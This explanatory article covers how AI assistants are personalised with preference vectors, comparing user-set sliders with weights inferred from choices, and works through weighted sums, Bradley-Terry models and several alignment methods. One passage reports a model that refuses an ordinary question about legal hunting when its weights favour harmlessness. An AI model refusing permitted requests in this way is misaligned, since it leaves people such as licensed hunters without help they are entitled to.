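# Preference sliders set by users and preference vectors inferred from their behaviour

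## What a preference vector is and where its numbers come from

A preference vector is a list of numbers that represents a person's priorities, such as how much they care about thoroughness compared with brevity. An AI system can use it to adapt its output to that person. The user may set the numbers with sliders or similar controls, or the system may estimate them from what the user chooses, rates, types or clicks. The two methods can give different numbers. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) traces this problem to psychological research of the early 1970s, which found only a partial match between the weights people report and the weights their judgements imply. The problem has become a practical one because AI assistants now ask users to state their priorities, in custom instructions and on settings pages such as ChatGPT's characteristics settings.

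Developers usually start by training an assistant on a single idea of what people like. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual training method, people compare responses and a separate reward model learns to predict their judgements as a score. Developers then train the assistant to produce responses that score well. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, from a course on the method, describes human preferences as multidimensional but "squashed into one number". A pooled model is trained on everyone's preferences together, with no information about the individual, and is the baseline that personalised models have to beat.

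### Two answers to one prompt

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether it is safe to take ibuprofen and paracetamol together. The system drafts two answers. Answer A runs to several paragraphs on doses, timing and who should avoid either drug. Answer B gives the gist in three sentences with one warning. Each answer receives a separate score between 0 and 1 for thoroughness, brevity and caution. Named qualities that are scored separately, like these three, are called reward attributes.

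| | Thoroughness | Brevity | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Answer B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Stated weights | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Inferred weights | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.15 |

The scores here are invented, but a real system can get them from a reward model. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, trained one partly on a dataset of 37,000 responses that people had graded from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The model can then grade any new response on attributes like these without a human grader.

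To combine the scores, the system multiplies each one by the user's weight for that attribute and adds up the results. This is the weighted sum, also called linear scalarization:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

where r₁ to rₖ are the attribute scores and w₁ to wₖ the weights. Say the user has moved three sliders to (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). Answer A gets 0.45 + 0.04 + 0.18 = 0.67, and answer B gets 0.25 + 0.18 + 0.15 = 0.58, so A wins. Now say the system ignores the sliders and looks at the user's past choices, from which it estimates (0.25, 0.6, 0.15). Answer A drops to 0.435 and B rises to 0.74. The same person, asking the same question, gets a different answer depending on how the system obtained the weights.

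Only part of that gap is needed to change the outcome. If the weights move in a straight line from the stated vector to the inferred one, the two answers tie less than a quarter of the way along, when the weight on brevity has risen from 0.2 to about 0.29. For a close pair like this one, a modest error in either method would be enough to change the outcome.

The weights in the example are non-negative and add up to one, as they do in *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Wang and colleagues instead treat the vector as a direction of length one and allow negative entries, so a user who wants help without padding can enter 0.8 for helpfulness and −0.6 for verbosity. Systems also use the numbers in different ways. A system can write several drafts and keep the one with the highest sum. Wang and colleagues put the numbers into the instructions of a model they have trained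 to follow them. Shen and colleagues train one specialised version of a model for each attribute and then blend the versions in proportion to the weights.

The weighted sum is a fairly strong simplification. It lets a high score on one quality make up for a low score on another. Under the inferred weights, answer B would still beat A with a caution score of zero. It also keeps the weights the same for every prompt. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) treats weights as dependent on the prompt and the pair of responses, and gives the example of a factual question, where accuracy matters far more than politeness. Someone who wants brevity in a cooking tip may well want every detail about a drug interaction. A single vector per user cannot express that difference, whether the user sets it or it is inferred from their behaviour.

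### From choices back to weights

The usual raw material for inferred weights is the pairwise comparison, a record that a user preferred one of two responses to the same prompt. People don't choose with perfect consistency, so the system needs a model of choice that allows for some noise. Nearly everyone in this field uses the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 and which also serves to rank chess players and sports teams from their wins and losses. Applied to the two answers, it gives

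P(user chooses A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(R_A − R_B)))

where R_A and R_B are the weighted sums and β is a choice-sensitivity factor. Only the difference between the sums matters. When the two are equal the chance is one half, and as the gap widens the chance approaches zero or one.

β determines how quickly the chance of choosing A approaches 0 or 1. With β at 0, the user chooses at random, whatever the weights. With β at 5, the chance of choosing A is about 0.61 under the stated weights and about 0.18 under the inferred weights. With β at 20, the two chances are 0.86 and 0.002. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls β the "rationality coefficient" and notes that the standard form of the model sets it to 1. Shen and colleagues use its inverse, a temperature that divides the difference, so a β of 5 is a temperature of 0.2.

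The factor β is necessary because of the scale of the scores. When scores run from 0 to 1 and weights add up to one, the difference between two sums can never exceed 1. With β fixed at 1, the model would therefore predict that a user picks a flawless answer over a worthless one only 73% of the time, which is unrealistically low. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports, from experiments and theoretical analysis, that overestimating β is especially harmful to the inferred preferences. In the example, this is because a system that assumes the user almost never slips would treat one careless tap on the longer answer as strong evidence that the user strongly prefers long answers.

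The formula also shows how a pooled model can fail users whose preferences differ. Suppose two users, one with each vector in the table, both make many choices between answers like these. They would pick A in about 39% of their combined choices. A pooled model fitted to those choices would favour B for both users, so the one who wanted the thorough answer would lose out every time.

The system infers weights by finding the vector under which the user's actual choices would have been most probable, often with an adjustment that pulls the estimate toward a starting guess. Shen and colleagues start every user at equal weights and update the estimate from the user's choices. In the example, equal weights would give A 0.57 and B 0.63, so a new user would see B, the short answer, before expressing any preference.

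A single choice reveals little about a user's weights. A user who picks B may care most about brevity, but may instead care most about caution, even though B is slightly worse on it. Weights of (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), with 0.7 on caution, still give B the higher score, by 0.58 to 0.55. Because the two answers are nearly level on caution, the choice between them carries almost no information about how much the user values it. More comparisons of the same kind would add little because, as Shen and colleagues point out, choices constrain the weights only along the lines on which the compared responses differed. Estimating the weight on caution would require the user to choose between answers that differ mainly in caution.

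This is manageable with three attributes but much harder when the system represents each response by thousands of numbers, as language models do internally. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. A person would guess that the student wants small classes or a liberal arts education. The Bradley-Terry model on its own treats Brown's earlier place in the alphabet as an equally good explanation, if alphabetical order is among the features.

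### Who supplies the numbers, and whether the dimensions have names

Whether the user or the system supplies the numbers is a separate question from whether the things the numbers measure have names a person could read. Discussions of sliders and inferred vectors often confuse the two.

The designer of a slider usually names its dimension in advance and the user supplies the number, as in the work of Wang and colleagues. A system that infers preferences usually estimates a latent vector whose dimensions are learned by the model and have no names, as in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024). It wouldn't make sense to put that vector on a settings page, because nobody could say what each number stands for.

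Other combinations exist. Shen and colleagues infer the weights from choices but define the attributes beforehand, so a user could in principle read the result. Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *DimSteer*, do roughly the reverse. Their writing tool samples several drafts for the user's prompt, finds the one to three stylistic directions in which the model's internal activity varies most, and has a second language model label them. It then shows each direction as a slider with a preview of the text at either end, so the user sets the numbers on attributes that the tool has proposed. Of the 16 people who tried it, 15 disagreed that they would have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt. The study was small and covered a writing task, but it suggests that a fixed menu of sliders leaves out things people care about once they see them. The labels can be wrong, so Mallavarapu and Gu treat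 each slider as a hypothesis that the user can test, ignore or reset.

Separating the choice of dimensions from the source of the weights matters because some common objections apply to only one of them. The objection that inferred preferences are opaque is about unnamed dimensions, so a system that infers weights over named attributes largely avoids it. People also object that sliders offer only what the designer thought of. This objection is about the choice of dimensions, so it applies equally to a system that infers weights over that same short list.

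### What counts as behaviour

Preferences can be inferred from many kinds of behaviour. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) list the kinds of evidence that robotics researchers had come to use, from demonstrations and comparisons to a person pushing a robot away or switching it off. They argue that all of these can count as choices that reveal what the person wants, often without the person intending it. With a language-model assistant, the evidence ranges from a rating on a hundred-point scale to the time a user spends on a reply.

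A more useful distinction for assistants is between active and passive personalisation. Active methods use judgements or statements that the user gives on purpose, while passive methods use traces such as engagement. The distinction comes from *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which invited 530 people to test assistants personalised with preferences they had given two years earlier. *PRISM-X* classes written instructions and ratings of responses as active, and demographics, full chat history, psychological characteristics and physical reactions, such as eye movements, as passive. Ratings count as active even though the system has to infer the weights from them, so a result about "inferred preferences" may rest on thousands of deliberate judgements or on none.

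The two kinds of evidence can conflict. In the same study, each participant talked with four models, and Kirk and colleagues compared several ways of identifying the participant's favourite. Ratings and the price the person would pay for a subscription gave the same favourite 72.3% of the time. Explicit measures agreed with behavioural signals, such as which model the person wrote to first and how much they typed, only about 30 to 39% of the time. With four models, two unrelated measures would agree about 25% of the time by chance. Typing a lot to a model therefore appears to be a poor sign of liking it, at least in conversations of a few minutes.

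Developers still have reason to use passive traces, because users rarely volunteer anything else. *UXBench* (2026) counted signs of dissatisfaction in 40,000 sessions with AI assistants and found 65 clicks on the dislike button, against 10,337 cases of users repeating themselves and 4,773 of users rephrasing a request. But repeating and rephrasing are ambiguous signals. A person may rephrase because the answer was bad, or because it made them realise what they had meant to ask.

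Chat history falls near the boundary between preferences that users set and preferences inferred from their behaviour. A follow-up such as "make it shorter" is a deliberate instruction about one answer, and it becomes evidence of the person's lasting priorities only when a system collects it for that purpose. *UPSHIFT* (2026) collects follow-ups in this way, assuming that on average they move the model toward responses the user likes better. It acknowledges that any single follow-up may simply continue the task, and relies on a stable pattern emerging over many of them. Earlier results give some reason for caution. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) trained models on the feedback implicit in two large collections of conversations, and found that using the content of that feedback improved performance on short, human-designed questions but not on longer and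 more complex ones. They tested general quality, not any one user's tastes, so their results bear only indirectly on personalisation.

For these reasons, a finding about one kind of evidence does not carry over to another. Clicks may fail to predict what a user wants even if deliberate ratings succeed, and people who accept one method may object to the other. Findings about effects on users do not carry over either. *Tailored to you* (2026), which followed people using personalised models over time, explicitly limits its conclusions to attributes that users had stated and leaves inferred ones to future research.

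### Where the disagreement lies

Designers have taken three positions on where the numbers should come from. Wang and colleagues let users state their weights, which gives people direct control over a trade-off they can see. Shen and colleagues infer the weights, because users may find it easier to choose between two answers than to assign a number to caution. Wojtowicz and colleagues also infer them, but show the user each inference in plain language and let the user edit it. The dispute among these positions is about accuracy, stability, autonomy and manipulation. Accuracy concerns whether stated or inferred weights better predict the responses a user will want, and whether either kind improves on a pooled model. Stability concerns whether the weights hold from one week or one task to the next. The dispute over autonomy is about whether people govern an assistant better by setting its priorities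 themselves or by having it learn them without being asked, which depends partly on whether they would ever open the settings page. The worry about manipulation is that an accurate record of what a person responds to would also be useful to anyone who wanted to influence that person.

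## The case for letting users state their weights

People who favour stated weights value them because users can read and change them, like any other setting. A user whose assistant keeps giving short answers can look at the weights to see why, and if they change the weights, the next answer follows the new ones. Stated weights also need no recorded history. Someone who wants thorough answers can ask for them before making any choices, whereas a system that infers weights has to start with a guess, such as equal weights.

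A stated weight is also easier to contest. Suppose a user puts most of the weight on caution and receives a reckless answer. The user chose the weight and can see it, so the fault must lie in how the system scored caution or applied the setting. If the system had inferred the weight, the answer could also have come from a wrong estimate, and the user would have no way to tell.

A person can want different things from an answer about cooking than from one about drug interactions, and Wang and colleagues note that preferences may also change over time. A user can move a slider whenever what they want changes, while an estimate built from months of choices would take longer to reflect the change.

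Some evidence suggests that people find preference sliders easy to use. Mallavarapu and Gu had 16 participants do the same five writing tasks twice, once with sliders and once by typing instructions. All 16 reported less mental demand with the sliders, and tasks took an average of 3.2 minutes with sliders and 5.7 minutes with typing. Participants' median rating of their own success was 6 out of 7 with both methods. But the study compared sliders only with typing, so it doesn't show whether people would find them easier than letting a system learn from their choices.

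### How one model obeys many weight vectors

One way to serve users with different weights is to train a separate model for each weight vector. With steps of 0.1, this takes 11 models for two attributes, 66 for three and 1,001 for five. Blending specialised versions of a model, as Shen and colleagues do, takes only one version per attribute. However, *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) points out that a combination rule then produces the intermediate trade-offs, which the model was not trained on.

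The alternative is to train one model that receives the weights as part of its input. At each training step, the system draws a random weight vector, gives it to the model along with the prompt, and scores the response by the weighted sum under those weights. Similar prompts appear with many different weights, and the best response differs each time, so the model can score well only if its output depends on the weights. After training, the user's weights replace the random ones.

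### Directional Preference Alignment, step by step

Wang and colleagues' method, Directional Preference Alignment, was a relatively early version of this idea, and its steps are easy to follow.

Wang and colleagues built their reward model by adding an output layer to Mistral-7B, a small open language model, so that it produces ten scores for any response. They trained it on the human-graded dataset described earlier and on UltraFeedback, a collection of 64,000 prompts with four responses each, graded by GPT-4. For their experiment they reduced the ten scores to two, each on a scale from 0 to 100. The verbosity score came from the human grades. The helpfulness score was an average of four of GPT-4's grades, for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. A slider labelled "helpfulness" in this system would therefore reflect what GPT-4 grades as helpful.

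The user's preference is a vector of length one, with the weight on helpfulness first and the weight on verbosity second, and the reward for a response is the weighted sum of its two scores. Fixing the length keeps the ratio between the weights and discards their overall size, so (8, −6) and (0.8, −0.6) are the same preference. Suppose a long answer scores 70 for helpfulness and 60 for verbosity, and a short one scores 60 and 40. Under (1, 0), which ignores verbosity, the long answer gets the higher reward, 70 against 60. Under (0.8, −0.6), the short answer does, because it gets 48 − 24 = 24 and the long one gets 56 − 36 = 20.

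Wang and colleagues trained their model only on directions between (1, 0) and roughly (0.71, −0.71), where the first number is the weight on helpfulness and the second is the weight on verbosity. They left out positive weights on verbosity because helpfulness and verbosity scores tend to rise together, so training for helpfulness already makes answers longer. That is sensible, but it means the model was never trained on the preferences of someone who enjoys long answers for their own sake.

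The fine-tuning uses rejection sampling. For each prompt, the system draws five directions and writes sixteen responses for each. The reward model scores the responses, and the system keeps the one with the highest weighted sum. It then trains the model to produce that response from that prompt and direction. The resulting model writes the responses for the next round. Wang and colleagues ran four rounds of about 60 GPU hours each. Because the starting model had not been trained on preference vectors, they trained a temporary model for the first round with SteerLM, an older method in which the prompt contains target scores. The temporary model wrote 80 responses per prompt across a range of targets.

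Wang and colleagues then tested ten directions on 2,000 prompts and plotted average helpfulness against average verbosity. Their model offered better trade-offs than the SteerLM model and than a model trained with DPO, a standard method that learns a single preference for everyone. Each round of training improved the trade-offs. But the scores came from the same reward model that had been used to choose the training responses. When GPT-4-turbo judged the answers to 805 prompts from a public benchmark, the model still beat SteerLM but was only competitive with DPO. Wang and colleagues suggest that their reward model and GPT-4-turbo rate answers by different standards. This matters for users too, because flaws in the reward model's scores limit how well a slider can work.

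In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) put target scores in the prompt instead of weights. They label each training response with the scores it received and train the model to reproduce the response given the prompt and those scores. This needs only supervised fine-tuning (imitating examples), and took about 10% of the GPU hours of training separate models by reinforcement learning. However, targets can be impossible to meet. Wang and colleagues, criticising SteerLM, give the example of a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with top marks for helpfulness and almost none for verbosity. Weights avoid this because some response always has the highest weighted sum. Yang and colleagues therefore let users state weights and convert them into targets with a formula. With two attributes, any attribute with a weight of at least one half gets the highest score in the training data as its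 target. An attribute with a weight of 0.3 gets a target 60% of the way up its range.

### Percentages in the prompt

MAESTRO, Lee and colleagues' method, puts the weights at the top of the prompt in plain English, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful," followed by a short description of each quality. Reinforcement learning trains the model on the weighted sum.

MAESTRO addresses which weights to train the model on. Training mostly on weights from the middle of the range produced a model that could trade off harmlessness and helpfulness but gave only a narrow set of answers for humour and helpfulness. Sampling weights near the extremes fixed this problem. Since nobody knows in advance which weights will be hard, MAESTRO keeps shifting its sampling toward those the current model handles worst.

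Lee and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B this way and tested eleven weight vectors for each pair of qualities. On harmlessness and helpfulness, the single model matched or beat eleven separately trained ones, and it took 8.95 GPU hours compared with 101.94 for the eleven. They also rescored every method's answers with reward models not used in training. MAESTRO kept its lead, but the scores for *Rewards-in-Context* fell sharply, which suggests that it had learned the quirks of the reward models used to train it.

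In another test, they gave the same prompts to the base model without the special training, and its answers barely changed with the numbers in them. The trained model's answers covered four to five times the range, even on a pair of qualities it had not been trained on. LLaMA-2-7B is small and dates from 2023, so current assistants may well respond better. Still, the result is a warning to anyone who types percentages into an ordinary chat window that they may have little effect.

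In one example from the paper, a user asks which animals they can hunt for fun, and the answer changes with the weights. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model lists deer, ducks and other game. With equal weights, it gives a similar list and adds a reminder about licences and local laws. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refuses. Most people would probably want a "harmlessness" slider to produce the middle answer, since the refusal is useless to a licensed hunter.

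He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, also put the weights in the prompt, but they add a penalty when the model's average scores stray from the user's vector. They measured how well the outputs followed the weights with Kendall's tau, which equals 1 when the order of the outputs matches the order of the weights. Their model scored 1.00 on both pairs of qualities they tested and showed no obvious loss of performance on weight vectors outside its training set. However, tau checks only the order, so a slider that changed the text imperceptibly at each step, always in the right direction, would also score 1.00. Separately trained models also scored 1.00 and blended ones averaged 0.98, so tau barely distinguishes the methods. They found a larger difference in hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible scores a method's answers cover. On humour and helpfulness,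 their model reached 14.2, against 6.7 for *Rewards-in-Context*.

No human user set the weights in any of these studies. Wang and colleagues drew them at random or spaced them evenly, the other two teams stepped through grids, and the main results are based on scores from reward models. He and colleagues acknowledge that human evaluation would provide stronger evidence. The studies do show that a small model can learn to follow numeric weights, as measured by its reward models. They do not address whether a person who wants moderately cautious answers would know to enter 0.4, or would notice the difference from 0.5.

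### The balanced answer that no weights select

A weighted sum can also make some answers impossible to select, whatever the weights. Suppose the system can produce three answers, with scores for thoroughness and brevity of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45). Many users would choose the balanced answer, and neither extreme answer beats it on both qualities. The table gives the weighted sums when the weight on thoroughness is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 and the rest is on brevity.

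| Weight on thoroughness | Thorough answer (1, 0) | Brief answer (0, 1) | Balanced answer (0.45, 0.45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

The balanced answer gets 0.45 whatever the weights. One of the two weights is always at least 0.5, so one of the extreme answers gets at least 0.5 and wins. A user who drags the slider from one end to the other would see the brief answer until the midpoint and the thorough one after it. If the balanced answer had scored (0.55, 0.55), it would have won for any weight between 0.45 and 0.55.

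The Pareto front is the set of trade-offs in which no score can rise without another falling. *ParetoHqD* (2025) notes that when this front curves inward, as it does here, only its endpoints can have the highest weighted sum. *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) describes another way to use the same weights, the Tchebyshev utility, which can reach any point on the front. It takes the best attainable score on each attribute as an ideal, multiplies each answer's shortfall from that ideal by the user's weight for the attribute, and picks the answer whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With equal weights, the largest weighted shortfall is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for each extreme answer and 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.275 for the balanced answer. The balanced answer therefore wins, as it does for any weight on thoroughness between about 0.36 and 0.64.

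*Panacea* (2024) disputes that the problem arises in practice. It offers a proof that, under assumptions it calls practical, a language model's attainable scores form a convex set, so weighted sums can recover the whole front. Averaging over answers gives some intuition for this. A model that chooses between the thorough answer and the brief one by coin toss averages (0.5, 0.5), which beats the balanced answer on both qualities. But a user reads one answer at a time, and someone who wanted balance would have good reason to complain about getting one of the extremes, even if the average score is good.

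It is unclear how often this affects real assistants. In a simple simulated game in which an agent collects fish and wood, He and colleagues found that training on a weighted sum let one goal dominate. MAESTRO also trains on a weighted sum, but its hunting answers include a sensible intermediate one. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) reports that most research in this area still reduces several rewards to a single number, though not always by a fixed weighted sum. It lists Lagrangian relaxation as one alternative, which maximises one score while keeping others above a minimum. For a quality such as caution about drug doses, a user might well prefer to set a minimum rather than a weight, because a minimum stops an answer's brevity from making up for its danger.

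### When one slider moves several qualities

Even when users can get the right answer, a slider may change more than its label describes. Mallavarapu and Gu's participants generally agreed that the labels were accurate (median 5 out of 7), but they were less sure that the sliders changed only what the labels described (median 4.5, not reliably above the neutral point of 4). Thirteen of the 16 participants used a view that highlighted what had changed in the text.

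Side effects arise when attributes are correlated. If a model's more helpful answers are usually also longer, then selecting for helpfulness selects for length. Some of this is unavoidable, because a thorough answer to a complicated question takes more words. But some of it comes from associations the model has learned between attributes that a writer could vary separately. For example, a text can be informal even if its long sentences make it hard to read.

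Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, worked out how to measure such side effects. They scored texts on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, using fixed formulas so that errors by a grading model would not muddy the results. A request then becomes an arrow from the original text's scores to the scores the user wants, and the rewrite produces another arrow. They split the gap between the two into miscalibration, which is going too far or not far enough in the requested direction, and side effects, which are movement at right angles to it:

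miscalibration = error along the request ÷ size of the requested change

side effects = movement at right angles to the request ÷ size of the actual change

Suppose a user asks for a text that is 0.4 harder to read and no more formal, and the rewrite is 0.3 harder and 0.3 more formal. Miscalibration is 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25. The actual change has a length of about 0.42, so the side-effect score is 0.3 ÷ 0.42, or about 0.71.

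That made-up rewrite is close to what they found. Across 2,048 requests, the best of the models they compared, Llama 3.3 70B, had a median side-effect score of 0.718, which means its rewrites typically changed other qualities of the text about as much as the requested ones. Larger and newer models were better at changing a text by the right amount but had nearly the same side effects. When asked only to make a text harder to read, Llama also made it more formal. It did worse on requests that went against the usual correlation, such as harder to read but less formal, with a median overall error of 0.535 against 0.404 for requests that followed it. The requests were in words, with "slightly" and "much" for degree, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. The figures may be out of date for current assistants, but size and recency alone had done little to reduce side effects up to then.

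Attempts to reduce the side effects had mixed results. They remained severe when the model was told not to change anything else. Generating many rewrites and keeping the best one helped, but it was slow and took a lot of computation. Reinforcement learning on a smaller model, covering only reading difficulty and formality, cut the average overall error from 0.300 to 0.119, but the average side-effect score rose from 0.147 to 0.160. The low starting score is a little misleading, because the untrained model had copied the original text unchanged in 13% of cases, which produces no side effects. Chang and colleagues also report that training nearly closed the gap in side effects between requests that followed the usual correlation and requests that went against it. Their figures show that this was mostly because the first group got worse, from 0.216 to 0.322, while the second improved only from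 0.330 to 0.317.

Other methods of control have the same problem. In *Controllable Preference Optimization*, Guo, Cui and colleagues (2024) add tags to the prompt that specify a level from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness. Their model scored 7.11 out of 10 on a general test of helpfulness with the helpfulness tag at its maximum, but 4.09 with the harmlessness tag at its maximum instead, even though the test was not made up of harmful requests. Their reported overall score of 7.69 is an average of the best result from each setting, and no single setting produced it.

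*Steering Without Breaking* (2026) changed the internal activity of diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in steps instead of writing it word by word. When it steered one model toward positive sentiment by changing 50 internal features, a classifier's confidence that the text was formal rose from 57.7% to 94.5%. With 20 features, interference was modest and control over sentiment was still strong, so it used 20. This suggests that a designer can limit side effects by limiting how much a slider changes the model's internal activity.

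It may be better to claim less for sliders. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026), which tested sliders with 12 people, concludes that qualities such as "funny" and "professional" depend on context and cannot be fully separated. It recommends treating sliders as tools for adjusting a particular text. Someone using a writing tool can compare drafts, and so can tolerate a slider that also changes other qualities. This defence is weaker for a setting that someone chooses once and that then affects hundreds of answers, because the user never sees how those answers would have read without it.

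### Who chooses the sliders

Users who state their weights control the numbers, but the developer usually decides which qualities can be weighted. Wang and colleagues' reward model produced ten scores, but their users would be able to weight only two. The choice often depends on which datasets and reward models already exist, which may be one reason so many studies use helpfulness and harmlessness. A user who cares most about whether an answer admits uncertainty may not get that from any setting of the available sliders. People's judgements may also depend on features, such as length, that they would not list among their priorities.

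Defenders can reply that a developer can publish a list of named attributes for anyone to criticise or suggest additions to. Nobody can do that with the unnamed dimensions of a latent vector. But the reply has little force unless developers also publish how they score each attribute. Users of Wang and colleagues' system could not have known from the name "helpfulness" that the grades came from GPT-4.

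Users can also add qualities to the list themselves. Mallavarapu and Gu's tool lets a writer type in a missing quality and builds a slider for it in about 20 seconds. *From Words to Widgets* turns preferences that users have already written in their prompts into sliders and other controls. Lee and colleagues found that a model trained on one pair of qualities could follow weights on another pair, which suggests that adding a quality may not always require new training.

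Letting users add qualities seems necessary, because automatic suggestions miss a lot. Mallavarapu and Gu cite an earlier test of their discovery method, in which eight people made 245 requests for stylistic changes in their own words. The top two suggestions for each prompt covered, on average, 43.6% of the kinds of change people asked for. But each added slider gives users another number to set and adds another quality that the existing sliders may disturb. Chang and colleagues expect training against such side effects to become harder as the number of dimensions grows.

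## The case for inferring weights from choices

Sliders can cover only the qualities that somebody has named, which people who favour inferred weights think leaves out too much. A reader may always prefer one explanation to another without being able to say why. Another may know that they prefer the shorter explanation but not whether brevity deserves a weight of 0.3 or 0.5. Both can still choose between two answers without naming a quality or setting a weight. Because nobody has to list the qualities in advance, patterns in many people's choices may also reveal dimensions that no designer thought of.

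Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, write that putting preferences into text can be "cognitively demanding and imprecise for complex tastes", so they ask users for a few choices between responses instead. But many easy choices can still add up to a lot of work, and their own comparison of methods rates user effort as low for systems that take text or weights, and high for four earlier systems that ask for comparisons as they go along. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also infer preferences from comparisons, and concede that users may find supplying them burdensome and unnecessary.

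### Preferences that are hard to put into words

The claim that people cannot name everything they care about has more evidence behind it. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 317 million judgements that people had already made about 2.8 million texts, such as which papers won prizes, which code changes a project accepted and which jokes got upvotes. They turned these judgements into 42 prediction tasks in seven fields.

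For each task, Spangher and colleagues compared three ways of predicting judgements about texts. The first used only programs that check the text, for example by counting the tests that a code change makes pass. The second also used a language model's scores for each text on written criteria, such as whether a paper compares its method with appropriate baselines. The third was a language model trained directly on the texts and the judgements. If the third predicts better than the second, the judgements contain a pattern that the written criteria miss. The researchers call this difference in performance an articulability gap.

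Better criteria might close this gap, so the researchers searched for them with four automatic methods. They used how often the last round produced new criteria to estimate how much further searching would add. A gap remained in every field. Programs and written criteria captured at least 85% of shared preference in coding, mathematics, law and journalism, but only 61 to 85% in peer review, creative writing and humour. The gap also tended to be larger where more people were involved in the judgement, with a correlation of 0.46.

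So most of what these groups rewarded could be put into words, even in the fields with the largest gaps. A handful of sliders would probably miss more, because no user could match that search for criteria while filling in a settings page. The main limitation is that Spangher and colleagues measured what groups share. Their model puts individual taste, which a preference vector is supposed to represent, in the same term as random noise. They also do not claim that the gap consists of tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot state, only that they have ruled out several other explanations.

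A smaller result concerns simulated individuals. In *VISTA*, Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026) describe a system that infers a latent vector from a person's answers and uses it to steer a language model. In one test, they simulated 23 people whose taste in food had two components, spiciness and vegetarianness. They gave one copy of the model a written description based on each person's exact taste, such as "this user strongly loves bold heat and somewhat prefers plant-based dishes". They steered another copy with a vector inferred only from the person's choices. The steered model did 4.4 points better at writing suggestions the person would prefer to the model's ordinary answer. When they added the exact coordinates to the description, the difference disappeared.

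The description named both qualities correctly, so it failed because its words were too coarse. This is good evidence for using numbers instead of adjectives. It is evidence for inferring those numbers from choices only if people are bad at setting them, because two well-set sliders would have contained the same information as the coordinates.

### What three choices can reveal

Suppose half of an assistant's users are concise-lovers, who pick the shorter of two answers with probability 0.8, and the rest pick it with probability 0.3. A new user picks the short answer three times in a row. A concise-lover would do this with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and anyone else with probability 0.3³ = 0.027. By Bayes' rule,

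P(concise-lover | three short choices) = (0.5 × 0.512) / (0.5 × 0.512 + 0.5 × 0.027) ≈ 0.95

The estimated probability that the user prefers short answers has risen from 50% to 95%, and the user has never had to think about brevity. If the user's fourth choice is a long answer, the probability falls to 84%, so one mistaken choice has a limited effect on the estimate.

Three choices are enough here only because the system already has a model, built from other people's choices, of which kinds of user exist and how each kind behaves. With no earlier users, the system could infer much less from the same three choices. A user who fits neither group would also be a problem, because the calculation has to divide all the probability between those two.

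### Variational preference learning

Variational preference learning, the method of Poddar and colleagues, learns how users differ by using their comparisons, because in practice nobody gives the system a list of user types. It needs comparisons from many users and a record of which ones came from the same person. It trains two networks together, an encoder and a reward model.

The encoder estimates a latent vector, z, from a user's comparisons. A language model first converts each response, along with its prompt, into a list of numbers called an embedding. A small network then combines the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses in each comparison, and an attention layer merges the results across all the user's comparisons. The output is a probability distribution over z, with a mean and a spread for every dimension. The spread represents uncertainty, so it should be wide for a user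 whose choices reveal little.

The reward model takes the embedding of a response and a value of z drawn from that distribution, and produces a single score, r. The Bradley-Terry model turns these scores into choice probabilities as before, but the scores now depend on the user. They need not be weighted sums, because z can change them in any way the network can learn. In principle, a single vector could therefore represent someone whose priorities change with the topic, which fixed weights cannot do. Poddar and colleagues did not test such users.

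Training adjusts both networks to make the following quantity as large as possible, averaged over users:

log P(the user's choices | z) − λ · KL(q(z | the user's comparisons) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards accurate predictions. If the reward model gives a probability of 0.8 to the option the user chose, the term is −0.22, and if it gives 0.5, the term is −0.69.

In the second term, q is the encoder's distribution for this user and p is the prior, a distribution that is the same for everyone, usually a bell curve centred on zero in every dimension. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from p, and λ sets how much that distance costs. In one dimension, with a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ, the divergence from a standard bell curve is

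KL = ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

The penalty is zero only when μ is 0 and σ is 1, in which case the encoder's output contains no information about the user. It discourages the encoder from giving each training user an arbitrary position, which would fit those users well but work badly for new ones. The two terms form a lower bound on the probability of the choices averaged over every possible z. Calculating that average directly would take too much computation.

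The encoder and reward model don't need retraining for each new user. In the language-model tests, the user answers two to eight comparisons from a fixed set, the encoder processes the answers in one pass, and the reward model uses the resulting z to score new responses. Developers can then train an assistant on these scores, with z as part of its input.

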